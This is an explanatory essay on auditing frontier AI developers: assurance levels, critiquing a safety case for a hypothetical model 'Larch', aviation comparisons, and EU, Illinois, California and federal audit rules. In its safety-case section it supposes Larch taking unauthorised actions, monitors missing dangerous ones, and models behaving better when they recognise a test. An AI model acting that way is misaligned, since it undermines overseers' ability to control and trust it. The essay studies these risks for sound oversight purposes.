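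Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, partly because auditors can already work at these levels, or nearly. They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, and in January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. Another reason is cost, which they guess, with great uncertainty, to be $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit. They think more assurance is worth buying only where a mistaken audit would do more harm. Audits at both levels can reveal carelessness but are not good at revealing fraud.

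SecureBio had four days with Astra, much less than the few weeks typical of AAL-1. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has access that looks more like AAL-2. This arrangement doesn't reach AAL-3, where the auditor may investigate anything, someone other than the developer pays for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports.

The upper two levels aren't feasible yet because nobody can rule out concealment. At AAL-3, auditors would have to account for nearly all the computing a company does. Suppose a company can perform 10²⁸ operations a year and 3% of them are missing from its records. The missing 3 × 10²⁶ operations would be enough to train three models at the computing threshold where American state laws start to apply. Auditors would need records the company can't forge that link each model to the computing that produced it. At AAL-4, they would also have to trust the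 chips, so they would want hardware that lets them verify what it is running, and they would take some chips apart to check that nobody had altered them. They would probably also need a government's help. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

Several people who wrote this proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would benefit from more demand for audits. The scheme is still useful because it makes auditors state their assumptions. But an AAL measures only how sure the auditor is, not how strict the standard is, so an AAL-4 audit could show with near certainty that a company keeps very weak commitments.

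### Taking a safety case apart

A reviewer who applies a standard of evidence usually starts from the developer's written argument. Larch's safety case might conclude that the model will cause no more than one hospital outage every nine years, on the strength of four claims:

- Larch does something unauthorised in about 3 of every 1,000 tasks.
- The monitoring software catches 98% of these actions.
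- One in 10,000 of the actions it misses ends in a hospital outage.
- Larch has no other way to cause an outage.

A reviewer can challenge a claim by showing that it is false or that the evidence for it is too weak. Outsiders often find it easier to show that the evidence is weak, since careful reading may be enough.

She could first check the rate of unauthorised actions by rerunning some of the tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It reports that repeated tests often expose errors in the original ones, or show that small changes in the instructions greatly change the results. She would then ask whether the tests measure the right thing. Hacking competitions, the Forum's example, may test a model's skill at puzzles more than its ability to attack real targets.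 Larch's office tasks may similarly reveal little about projects that last a week.

To assess the monitoring software, she would ask who designed the planted actions and then try to get past the software herself. She should also check that it is switched on, because the Forum points out that documents describe how a company meant its safeguards to work and may not match what is running.

The one in 10,000 is the weakest number. Larch has run for a year without causing an outage, but only about 1,100 unauthorised actions slipped through in that year. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one outage per 365 such actions, or three outages a year. If the developer defends the number by citing this record, it is treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there is none, which the Forum lists among the common flaws that reviewers find.

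To test the last claim, the reviewer can list routes to an outage herself, perhaps with help from a hospital director, before she reads the developer's list and compares the two. Her list might include contractors, a stolen copy of the model, or the helper programs that Anthropic's monitors once ignored.

Even if each claim holds up on its own, the claims may not support the conclusion together. Multiplying the numbers is valid only if the actions the software misses are no more dangerous than the ones it catches. If one in 10,000 unauthorised actions could cause an outage, and the software misses 2% of all unauthorised actions but 20% of those that could cause an outage, outages will be ten times as frequent as the safety case predicts. The reviewer should also look for circular arguments. For example, the developer might argue that Larch isn't hiding anything because the software has found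 nothing, and that the software works because Larch isn't hiding anything.

The safety case may still be worth repairing. If the developer cuts Larch off from outside networks for most tasks, much less depends on the one-in-10,000 figure. The reviewer can then endorse a narrower conclusion and list the changes that would make it out of date, such as a new model or longer tasks. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to include such a list, so that the finding lapses automatically when one of the changes occurs.

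The Forum values this kind of work but gives it a limited role, writing that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". More contestable is its view that developers may bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which lets the developer decide when an outside check happens and how deep it goes. The Forum also counts it as an outside assessment when specialists help a developer carry out its own tests, though it says that such work is less about evaluating the developer's claims. It admits that there are no technical standards for these evaluations, so different assessors' results are hard to compare.

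### What aviation has that AI lacks

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect manufacturers to show that a failure likely to destroy an airliner will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The hospital limit above is about as strict. Larch performs about 912 million tasks in 50 years, so the state allows one outage in that many tasks. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that Larch meets the limit, the developer would need about 2.7 billion tasks without an outage.

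Aircraft engineers can't wait a billion hours either, which is more than 100,000 years. They work out the answer from the parts. If each of two systems fails once in 100,000 hours and an aircraft crashes only if both fail in the same hour, the chance of a crash in any hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in 10 billion.

The calculation works because engineers have measured how often each part fails, have good reason to think that the two failures are independent, and can list most of the ways the aircraft could crash. The design then flies for decades, and investigators correct the numbers after accidents. An AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and it may behave better when it recognises a test, which a fuel pump can't do. Larch and the software that watches it may fail together, especially if both run on similar models. The developer will probably replace Larch within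 months, before it has much of a track record.

Ziosi and colleagues cite two attempts to adapt risk management methods from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. These methods give developers a more systematic way to look for dangers, but they can't supply the missing failure rates. If a regulator now set a limit of one outage in 50 years, it would mostly receive estimates made by multiplying guesses together.

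Some limits don't need a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal, "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which an outsider could begin to apply to Larch now. She would ask whether anything else would protect the hospitals if the monitoring software stopped working. Larch would fail, because nothing else protected them in the earlier example of the department that switched the software off.

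### What the law demands

Laws and agreements in Europe and the United States combine these standards differently. The FRONTIER Act in the table is only a proposal.

| Rule | Who chooses the evaluator | Standard | Who sees the result | Can anyone stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The Code's rules on testing and the developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
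| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The Act's duties, including the duty to follow the developer's own framework | The public and the state, both with redactions | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an evaluator | Methods proposed by the evaluator and considered by the state | The parties, since SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish an assessment | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers would need a licence | Federal rules for each tier of risk | Developers would publish their safety frameworks | Yes, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency |
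| White House Accord | The developer, in OpenAI's case | Whatever the developer and evaluator agree | Whatever their agreement allows | No |

### Europe

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. Brundage and colleagues find that the Code covers more of the risks they want auditors to examine than the California and New York laws do.

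Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, a developer must have independent outside evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it itself. To qualify, evaluators must know the relevant field, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. To count as independent, they must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and they must reach their conclusions free from its control.

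The appendix exempts a developer from using an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least about as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process. But the developer makes that comparison first, so its own judgement can determine whether an outside evaluation happens. Boeing's classification of its flight software had a similar effect. The second case is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since there are few evaluators, a company that doesn't want one may find this exemption easy to use.

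The developer also sets the criteria for acceptable risk, although it has to justify them to the AI Office. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act itself, which have applied since August 2026. It can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the Commission used these powers to have a model evaluated, it would choose the evaluator, rather than the developer doing so.

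### Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, so no developer has had to undergo one yet.

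The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rules to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model crosses one. Every year an outside auditor assesses the company's internal controls and checks whether it has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act.

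Illinois has therefore given legal force to promises that the companies write themselves. If Larch's developer raised its limit from 5 to 10 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks, it would have to publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would apply the new limit. The Illinois General Assembly did define a catastrophe, as an incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several specified ways. A hospital outage that killed 40 patients and did little damage to property wouldn't count. But the Assembly set no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be.

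The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule is closer to a standard of evidence, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state agency and the attorney general are also entitled only to the redacted version.

A company can choose and pay its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. If the company skips the audit, the fine is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A thorough audit (AAL-2) might cost $1 million or more, so a first fine could be cheaper. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

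The Act has no procedure for blocking a release on safety grounds. To legally operate a frontier model in the state, a company must pay a fee and file a form about its owners, offices and contacts, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* notes that the auditors need no licence or certificate and answer to no disciplinary board. They must be competent and have experience of working with experts on the safety of frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few candidates at first, because accounting firms may know too little about AI, and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. Miller's *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* (2026) reports that technology lobbyists said they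 would seek amendments before the law takes effect, so the details could still change.

### California

California has started by regulating the auditors. One of two bills that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their expertise and explain which tests and methods they would use. They can charge market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

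Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. The main legal benefit of hiring one is that a court can consider a proper audit if someone sues the developer for harm caused by its AI, though the audit doesn't settle the case. The organisations report to the state each year on their methods and funding, so officials can compare how they work.

AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A March 2026 draft, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, banned conflicts of interest and made the state agency responsible for handling misconduct reports.

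Illinois requires audits but has no system for accrediting auditors, which California is building even though it leaves audits optional. A developer could hire a California-approved auditor to meet the Illinois requirement and cite the approval as evidence of the auditor's competence. The timing is awkward because California's criteria are due on the same day the Illinois requirement takes effect.

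### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act would create a national system for overseeing advanced AI. Two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced it with four colleagues in July 2026, according to Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan's office's *What They’re Saying* describes risk-based tiers in which the largest developers would publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the people who check the developers would need a licence, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill was still with a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

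That emergency power covers dangers that are already visible, and it could be used before or after a release. A separate bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would intervene earlier. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of the most powerful systems would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. Under this bill, the government would choose the evaluator.

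A federal law could also replace part of the Illinois system. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules that its agency has designated as at least equivalent to the state's, including on independent audits. The White House Accord can't replace the state's rules because it is voluntary. OpenAI chose the evaluators for the assessments it has linked to the accord and negotiated the terms with them.

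### Do fixed standards turn into box-ticking?

One objection to all these rules is that nobody knows yet what a good audit of an AI company consists of. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. Illinois's requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards" has the same problem, since auditors have had no chance to agree on standards for frontier AI.

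A law that named particular tests would become outdated. If a state had required every developer in 2024 to test its finished models for dangerous skills shortly before release, the rule wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during internal testing. Developers might also have spent money on passing the required tests instead of on better ones, and the public might have mistaken a pass for proof of safety.

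Brundage and colleagues share the worry about a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own measures and follow unexpected leads, and their proposed "auditor of auditors" to update the rules as fast as the industry changes. California's agency must regularly review its criteria, with advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. A law can also specify what a developer must prove and let the developer choose the method. For example, it could require Larch's developer to show that its tests would probably have caught a dangerous model, using the best tests available that year.

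This flexibility gives auditors more room to be lenient, and in Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's auditors were lenient even though they had agreed measurements and a fixed legal limit. An auditor who has to decide whether a safety case is "adequate" would find it much easier to please her client.

Simple checklists can also be useful. Checking whether every safeguard was switched on, for every group of users and every kind of task, might have caught both Anthropic's missing filters and the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Fixed rules suit such questions because the answers are clear, a second auditor can check them, and the questions will stay relevant when the models change. Fixed rules are much less suited to claims about a model's hidden aims, because the best method for assessing those claims may be different next year.

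If audits aren't required until the methods are ready, evaluators will miss some of the practice they learn from, and few will build a business around audits that nobody has to buy. Early audits will probably vary in quality. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for independent checks on the quality of audits and publish the results. If another team repeated a random fifth of the Illinois audits, the state could find out which auditors were missing problems without waiting for an accident.
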